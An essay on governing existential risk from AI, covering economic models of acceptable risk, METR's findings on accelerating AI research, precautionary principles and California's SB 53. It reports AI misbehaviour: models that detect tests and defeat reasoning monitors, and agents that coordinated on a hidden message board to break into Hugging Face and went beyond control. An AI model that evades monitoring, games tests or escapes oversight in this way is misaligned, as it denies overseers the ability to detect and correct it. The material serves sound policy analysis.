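Studies can show how much an early rule hinders innovation, but the benefit of acting early depends on whether a later rule would still work. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress could still pass a better drug law to protect future patients. An existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, might leave no chance to correct the rules afterward.

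### Bostrom's case against trial and error

People have mostly learned to manage disasters such as wars, droughts and epidemics by living through them repeatedly, and Bostrom observes that this trial and error has shaped how people think about risk. Even the world wars and the Black Death left humanity able to recover. Nobody could learn from extinction, so Bostrom concludes that governments have to foresee existential dangers and pay to prevent them before one has occurred.

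He also doubts that institutions built for survivable disasters will cope with existential risks. An insurer can price a flood policy using records of past floods, but it has no record of human extinction to study. A long history of survival is also weak evidence of safety, because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived.

This argument rules out learning from the catastrophe itself, but not from theory or near misses. Physicists on the Manhattan Project used calculations rather than a trial explosion to dismiss the fear that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Governments reacted in time to a danger that might have ended civilisation,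 but they could do so only because the crisis stopped short of war.

### What a government needs in order to react

Learning from failure requires survivors who have the power to change course. Extinction would prevent this, and so could a permanent dictatorship, even if billions of people lived under it. That is why the definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

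The danger also has to become visible while it is still small. AI systems may make this difficult if they behave differently when they recognise a test. A good test result is therefore less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reviews the safety report on a model that Google released in October 2026. The model notices much more often than its predecessors did that it is being tested, and the evidence conflicts on how much this affects its results. It can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning, though it then does worse on hard problems.

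The government must also have enough time to make a rule and enforce it between the first convincing sign of danger and the point of no return. Congress took about eight months to act after the elixir deaths of 1937. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose AI until 45 months after ChatGPT's release.

Finally, the government must be able to stop or undo what has gone wrong, but nobody can recall published model weights or a spreading virus.

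Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An engineered pandemic might be obvious from the first week and leave many survivors, yet spread faster than any government could act. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four held would be about 41%. The conditions are probably related, though, since a danger that people notice early also leaves more time to respond.

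### The two-period example with a terminal loss

In Gans's model of learning by doing, a government can accept a higher probability of harm from AI if it can discover the harm and withdraw the technology, which it can do only if it survives. In the earlier example, AI brought a benefit *b* of 1 in each of two periods, the second period counted for 0.9 as much as the first (*δ*), and harmful AI did damage of 4. The highest acceptable probability of harm was 39% for a government that could learn in this way, compared with 25% for one that could learn nothing. Gans had in mind harms such as misinformation and job losses, so applying his model to extinction takes it beyond its original purpose.

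Suppose that harmful AI instead causes a terminal loss *D* of 1,000, after which there is no second period. If the probability of harm is *μ*, adopting AI is worth 1 − 1,000*μ* in the first period. With probability 1 − *μ*, AI proves harmless and society gains another 0.9 in the second. The total is 1.9 − 1,000.9*μ*, which falls to zero when *μ* is about 0.19%, or one in 527. The general formula for this threshold is (1+*δ*)*b*/(*D*+*δb*).

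The threshold falls mainly because the loss is so much bigger, but learning also stops being useful. With a terminal loss, a government that studied every result would have the same 0.19% threshold as one that ignored them all, because the only result that could change its decision would arrive along with extinction.

The loss of 1,000 is an assumption. The threshold would be about 1.9% with a loss of 100 and 0.019% with a loss of 10,000, so a government can't use the calculation to decide how much AI risk to accept.

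It also leaves out the possibility of testing AI first. Suppose a quick, safe test catches 90% of dangerous systems and never rejects a harmless one. The threshold then rises to about 1.9%, or to about 16% if the test catches 99%. This supports the controlled trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, but regulators need to know how accurate their test is. If they believe it catches 99% of dangerous systems when it catches 90%, they will accept more than eight times as much risk as they should.

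AI might also remove other dangers. Suppose that without AI, something else, such as an engineered pandemic, has a 1% chance of causing the same terminal loss, and that harmless AI would prevent it. The threshold then rises from 0.19% to about 1.2%. Refusing AI is therefore also risky for a government that faces other existential risks that AI could reduce.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

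Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied the same trade-off using standard estimates of what people will pay to live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction.

By those estimates, a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times their annual consumption. As people get richer, they become less willing to risk their lives for more wealth. With 10% growth and a 1% annual existential risk, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If the annual risk were 2%, the limit would be five times, which Americans have already passed, so they should never start using AI.

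How long society should keep using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, Jones finds that society should use AI for 40 years. The total risk of extinction would be about one in three, and people would be 55 times richer if humanity survived. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%.

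In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The number *γ* measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

| *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
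| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, the satisfaction a person can get from consumption has a ceiling, and someone who already lives comfortably is close to it, so even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. Longer life can justify more, because the person is risking years of life to gain more of them, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones assumes that AI would cut the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

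These cutoffs are far above 0.19% because Jones assumes a smaller loss relative to the gain. At his 4.9% cutoff, the loss from extinction is about 19 times society's potential gain from AI, while in the two-period example it is more than 500 times the gain. In his model, placing more weight on future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it above 90% if AI also lengthens lives, because later generations would live longer too.

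Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. With *γ* at 2, either risk is too high if AI only raises economic growth to 10%, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. Infinite consumption alone would justify a 5% risk but not a 10% one. The economic case for accepting the risk therefore depends largely on medical advances, and on the assumption that people cannot get them more safely.

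Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, but his calculations leave out that option. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends his paper, adds it. The post's results, corrected in August 2025 for a coding error, show that pausing before adopting AI is the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, and that view would lower all his cutoffs.

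### What prevention is worth

A government that expects AI to arrive anyway can spend money to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

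In Jones's main example, however, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national output would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation includes only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size would raise the best share to 29.5%.

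Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending on safety averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. The biggest weakness of these estimates is that nobody knows how much safety an extra billion dollars would buy. Jones still told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

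In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should not be guided by one popular argument for such spending, which counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this by limiting spending to what present citizens would pay for their own safety.

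### How fast AI research is moving

A government that intends to react has less time if AI is speeding up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

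According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but considered that share very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is a poor guide to a company's progress. Human researchers still directed the work.

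The index could overstate progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster than it was. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident.

Outsiders could not have seen much of this acceleration. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included models the company had not released. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have believed that the rate of progress had hardly changed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's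 August risk report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing it might show competitors how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean that governments and the public have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

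Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant overall acceleration of its research, and it rated the risk of such an acceleration as low for now, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). Its evidence included a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but humans still had to revise about 88% of changes. Staff handed 11.9% of changes over entirely to AI in September, up from 7.5% in April.

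Google DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so progress may not have accelerated, though the data do not rule it out. Six weeks later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster progress to AI's help in developing new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The two companies may have been progressing at different speeds, or Google may have noticed the change later.

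To see what these estimates imply for response time, suppose that at the earlier pace it would take 24 months to get from a model that gives a clear warning to one that could cause a catastrophe. The last column compares this with the EU's 45-month delay in enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

| Speed compared with the earlier pace | Basis | Months from warning to danger | Progress during a 45-month delay, in months at the earlier pace |
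|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google DeepMind's conclusion | 24 | 45 |
| 1.3 | METR's low figure, and close to Google's index | 18 | 59 |
| 2 | METR's main estimate | 12 | 90 |
| 3 | METR's high figure | 8 | 135 |

In this example, a government that acted as quickly as Congress did in 1938 would be just in time even at the highest speed of AI research. A delay of 45 months would be too long even if research had not sped up at all. Google's report is therefore only partly reassuring. The speed of research matters more if the danger is further off. If the danger would come ten years after the warning at the earlier pace, a 45-month delay would be short enough with research going twice as fast, but not three times as fast.

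The figures in the table are illustrative, because nobody knows how far apart the warning and the danger would be, and a test score is a poor measure of danger. AI could also speed up safety research, which would help governments learn, but elections, court hearings and negotiations between countries would take about as long as before.

Even the people who collect evidence for governments have struggled to keep up with AI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain why they issued an early update to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 30 countries. In the nine months since the first edition, AI's best score on a set of very difficult expert questions had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

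### The case for relying on adaptation

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, believes that the benefits of AI outweigh its dangers, which he considers speculative. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued against both banning advanced AI and regulating it heavily. He reasoned that a country that gave up the technology could not stop others from building it, and would lose a tool for managing the dangers of other fast-moving technologies. He preferred that governments support research into AI that would be friendly to humans.

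The sociologist Steve Fuller goes further in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He thinks that people lack the power to build a weapon that would annihilate humanity, and that they could eventually recover from their mistakes. He compares the fear of existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to make people believe in God even if they think he is very unlikely to exist.

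Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made probably the most detailed case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Methods can improve quickly, but organisations have to redesign their work before they can use them, and they do this especially slowly where mistakes could kill people. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. In 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

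Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI spreads this slowly, people have time to notice problems and correct them. They would focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Better computer security, for example, protects against attacks by both humans and AI. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and a mistake by one company could affect everyone.

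Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of existential risk. In a 2024 essay, they described three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can use past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with good records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too weak to justify restricting people's freedom in a democracy, where a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine.

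A related argument is that smaller failures will come first. A company is unlikely to put an AI system in charge of something vital until the system has proved reliable in less important work, so flaws should appear while they can do little harm. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit this prediction, since they exposed dangerous behaviour without killing anyone.

### How well that case holds up

How fast AI spreads through the economy is good evidence about harms that depend on wide use, such as mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about a model that escapes control inside the company that built it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. AI companies have also adopted AI for their own research faster than almost any other business, so its slow spread through hospitals and factories would not necessarily slow the development of more dangerous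 models.

Small failures will probably precede large ones if AI systems fail through carelessness or confusion. An agent that ignores instructions in a big task has usually ignored them in smaller ones. This is less certain if a capable system recognises when people are testing it and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus also has no reason to release a milder one first.

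Even when a small failure comes before a catastrophe, people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a developer discovers that a model has lied and trains it until the lies stop appearing. The developer may have made the model honest, or may have taught it to lie in ways that are harder to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the probability estimates is harder to answer. Both of the tournament's median estimates, 3% and 0.38%, are above the 0.19% threshold in the two-period example, but that threshold depends on an assumed loss of 1,000. Anyone who chooses a large enough loss can justify almost any restriction, which is what Fuller dislikes about Pascal's wager. But weak estimates don't justify confidence that the risk is low either, so someone who says it is safe to wait is also relying on a judgement that nobody can verify.

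The uncertainty therefore favours measures that would be useful whether the risk is high or low. One is resilience, which usually has to be built before the harm occurs. A hospital cannot stockpile protective equipment after a pandemic has started, and a software company gains little from repairing a weakness once attackers have used it. McGinnis's research into friendly AI would also have to come before the harm. These critics mostly oppose early restrictions on AI, but they accept or even encourage other kinds of early action.

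Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience proposals still depend on some people surviving to recover. Shelters and vaccines, for instance, can turn what would have been an extinction into a survivable disaster if they keep enough people alive. Resilience would offer little protection against an AI system more capable than the people trying to resist it. Narayanan and Kapoor probably disagree with Bostrom's side most about whether such a system is possible, and how soon.

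### Precaution against catastrophe

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has criticised the precautionary principle for decades but defends a version of it for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the strict principle is paralysing because every option carries risks. A regulator forbidden to take any step that could cause serious harm can neither approve a new drug, which could poison people, nor reject it, since patients could die without it.

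In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower principle, under which regulators should give special attention to catastrophic dangers even when they are unlikely. Regulators should still consider what each precaution would cost and, if they can, how likely the danger is. Where nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a method known as maximin. He limits this method to cases where the worst outcomes are truly catastrophic and the precaution neither costs too much nor creates a comparable catastrophe.

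Sunstein's principle partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor because it does not require a reliable estimate of extinction risk before a government acts. Officials must still consider the cost of acting, but the principle would support an inexpensive safety test even if experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of ten.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states have a legal duty to regulate the existential risk from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large it is. It bases this duty on the precautionary principle combined with the human right to life. It regards the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that applies to any serious and possibly irreversible harm, not only to environmental damage. The right to life obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

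Druzin and colleagues accept that most experts who warn about extinction do not call it likely. They criticize existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, for dealing with narrower problems such as privacy, discrimination and consumer safety. Their argument would shift the burden of justification to governments that do nothing.

It is less useful for deciding what a government should do. Lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and no international court could easily force a major power to regulate its AI companies. Even a state that accepted the duty could claim to have met it with anything from a reporting requirement to a ban.

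### Whether precaution also forbids regulation

Regulation can also create risks, such as by delaying a medicine or driving AI research to a country with weaker rules. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky warned that if people may try only what they already know to be safe, they lose chances to reduce existing dangers. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may sometimes be safer, because it could shorten the period in which humanity is powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on protection.

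The strict principle fails this test because it forbids both releasing an AI system that might cause extinction and blocking one that might prevent a deadly pandemic. Maximin, which compares worst outcomes, gives no answer if extinction is the worst outcome both with advanced AI and without it. A government then has to judge whether extinction is more likely with advanced AI or without it.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom avoids this difficulty by referring to reductions in *net* existential risk, which count any danger a policy adds. Suppose a rule would lower the chance of extinction by AI from 1% to 0.6%. If it also raised the chance of extinction from other causes by 0.1 percentage points, it would still reduce the total by 0.3 points. If it raised the other risks by 0.5 points, a government that cared only about preventing extinction should reject it.

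A rule that delays AI could also delay medical advances that would save lives. If AI halved a death rate of 1% a year, as Jones supposes, delaying this by one year would lead to about 40 million more deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Lowering the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would prevent the same number of expected deaths. This comparison understates the case for delay, because many of the people whom better medicine saved in a given year would be old, whereas extinction would also kill the young and prevent anyone from being born afterwards. Still, a long delay that barely reduced the risk would be hard to defend.

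A rule could itself be an existential risk. Bostrom has suggested that some future technology might be so easy to misuse that only near-total surveillance could prevent disaster. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that building such a system would probably do more harm than good. A state that could watch everyone would not need to stop pandemics to stay in power, and might start them. Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment could reduce the danger without giving any government that much control.

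Sunstein's principle would therefore count against permanent worldwide surveillance, but it would allow most of the rules governments have considered for AI. Legislators can relax a testing requirement that proves useless, though it may delay useful products until they do.

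## Early rules that can be relaxed or tightened as evidence arrives

Legislators writing an AI safety rule today can't know whether it will work, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm. A government can ease this dilemma by choosing early rules that are easy to change or that make evidence arrive sooner.

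*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper argues that ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because companies hold much of the missing evidence and often prefer to keep it private. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court.

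Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, such as registering powerful models, reporting risk assessments and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Their opponents reply that weak evidence also produces bad law. Martin Casado, a technology investor, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they know how much more dangerous AI is than other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should rest on strong evidence. Casper and colleagues largely accept this for substantive rules, so much of the dispute is about whether process rules impose little burden. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. That seems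 too confident, since the EU's privacy law, which consists largely of rules about how companies handle data, probably deterred some new apps. A reporting duty that covers only the largest AI developers should do much less damage.

### How biologists paused gene splicing

Two earlier technologies show how a rule can change after scientists learn more. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Nobody knew, and Berg postponed the experiment.

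In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required it.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on these ideas. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

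Biologists then tested these fears and found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium survived poorly in the human gut and could not easily become an epidemic germ. In another experiment, DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions. From 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria, so the early caution doesn't seem to have held the industry back for long.

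The NIH could loosen its guidelines easily because it had written them itself. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. If it had put the 1976 precautions into a statute, relaxing them would have required another Act of Congress. The Asilomar scientists also kept their task small by discussing laboratory accidents and leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

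### How governments tightened the ozone treaty

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Laboratory chemistry showed that chlorine destroys ozone, and measurements showed that CFCs were building up in the air. But scientists' models had failed to predict the hole, and they had no clear proof that ozone was thinning over the rest of the world. Research aircraft were flying through the hole as the diplomats met, and two weeks after the signing the scientists announced that ozone was lowest where a chlorine compound was most concentrated, which was strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole.

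The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. It also required expert panels to review the science at least every four years. After a review, a two-thirds majority of members can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, if it includes enough of the main users. The change then binds every member without each parliament having to ratify it. Members used this power in 1990 to require a complete end to CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

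The original 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for decades and would have kept accumulating. It was useful because it got governments and companies started while the evidence was incomplete, and gave them a quick way to do more.

### What AI has in common with these cases

Only a few companies develop frontier AI, just as a few chemical companies made most CFCs. Training a leading model also takes enormous amounts of computing power, which outsiders can measure.

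But two AI models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas a ton of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever releases it. Biologists could also trust their tests because bacteria behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

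The incentives differ too. Hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA in 1974, and the biologists lost little more than time during a seven-month pause, whereas AI companies earn billions of dollars a quarter. A review every four years would also be far too slow for AI. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every 131 days, as METR measured from 2023, it would double about 11 times between reviews.

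### What early rules cost and what they teach

Given the evidence dilemma, it seems reasonable to judge an early rule by how much harm it would do if the danger turned out not to be real, and by what a government would learn from it in the meantime. The table compares seven instruments. Legislators write a trigger rule in advance, and it takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability or measurement, or when a stated kind of incident occurs.

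| Instrument | Cost if the danger is unreal | What a government learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and test results | Staff time, and perhaps some trade secrets | What developers test for, and how |
| Incident reporting | Small, because there will be few serious incidents to report | Which failures happen, and how often |
| Whistleblower protection | Very small | What companies leave out of their reports |
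| Trigger rule | Regular measurement, and delays after false alarms | How close models are to the threshold |
| Expiry date | Uncertainty for companies about what comes next | Little by itself, but legislators must review the rule |
| Supervised trial | Delay for companies and work for the regulator | How a product behaves with real users |
| Emergency power | Small unless an official misuses it | Little, unless companies must rehearse a shutdown |

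Disclosure and incident reporting do best in this comparison. Researchers want them too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on governments to set up reporting by frontier developers to help scientists study the risks.

An expiry date can prevent a mistaken rule from lasting by default, but legislators may renew it. Congress meant the Internet Tax Freedom Act to last three years and eventually made it permanent. The time limit also has to suit the technology. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and blocked states from regulating how companies build AI. Both the auditing duty and the main limits on states would have ended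 after three years unless Congress renewed them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year block of this kind because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Supervised trials let a company try a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator has run such a scheme since 2016. Trials suit products whose failures are small and easy to reverse. They are less suitable for an AI model that might escape, because OpenAI's models did their damage during a test.

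An emergency power is worth preparing because a government would have no time to create one during a crisis. Courts may block its use, as they often did with OSHA's emergency standards. A law that specifies exactly what evidence justifies a shutdown would probably survive a challenge more easily than one that relies on a general phrase such as "grave danger".

### California's two AI safety bills

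California has tried a demanding approach and a light one. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations to train |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care | Required for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
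| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main legal threat | Lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's reporting and disclosure rules |

SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, note that its liability rules were modest compared with other industries' rules, since they applied only to mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Several of the largest developers still fought the bill, and OpenAI's leaders opposed it. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that eight California members of Congress told Governor Newsom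 the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical.

Newsom defended his veto mainly by arguing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet a year later, after a panel of scholars had advised him, he signed a law that also covers only the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. He evidently accepted a crude threshold once the duties attached to it were light. Casper and colleagues had defended such thresholds on similar grounds, since a company wrongly covered by one only has to fill in some forms.

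SB 53 is mainly a process rule. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and update it at least once a year. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the framework must explain how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that large developers must also publish a risk assessment with each new model and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

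*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this approach as a direct answer to the evidence dilemma. Companies know the technology best, so they choose their own safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks what they say. Lobbying also shaped California's AI law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects if they speak up.

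### SB 53's first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its biggest test came that July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In August, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests may not have applied. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement to show increased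 catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. They object that a developer often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity, even though OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 AI agents had found a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems and that 700 of them joined the attack.

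Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. It would at least have required an outside auditor to inspect OpenAI's safety practices, though nobody can know whether an audit would have found the flaw. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was always meant to change as threats changed. A spokesperson for the state's emergency office said the law was never intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

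It is hard to judge what else SB 53 has achieved. Companies send their incident reports to the state confidentially, and officials do not have to publish summaries until 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

California's attorney general then turned to older law, suing OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging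 Face hack*). If the allegation is true, a broader reporting rule would have given the state most of this information months earlier, without an investigation.

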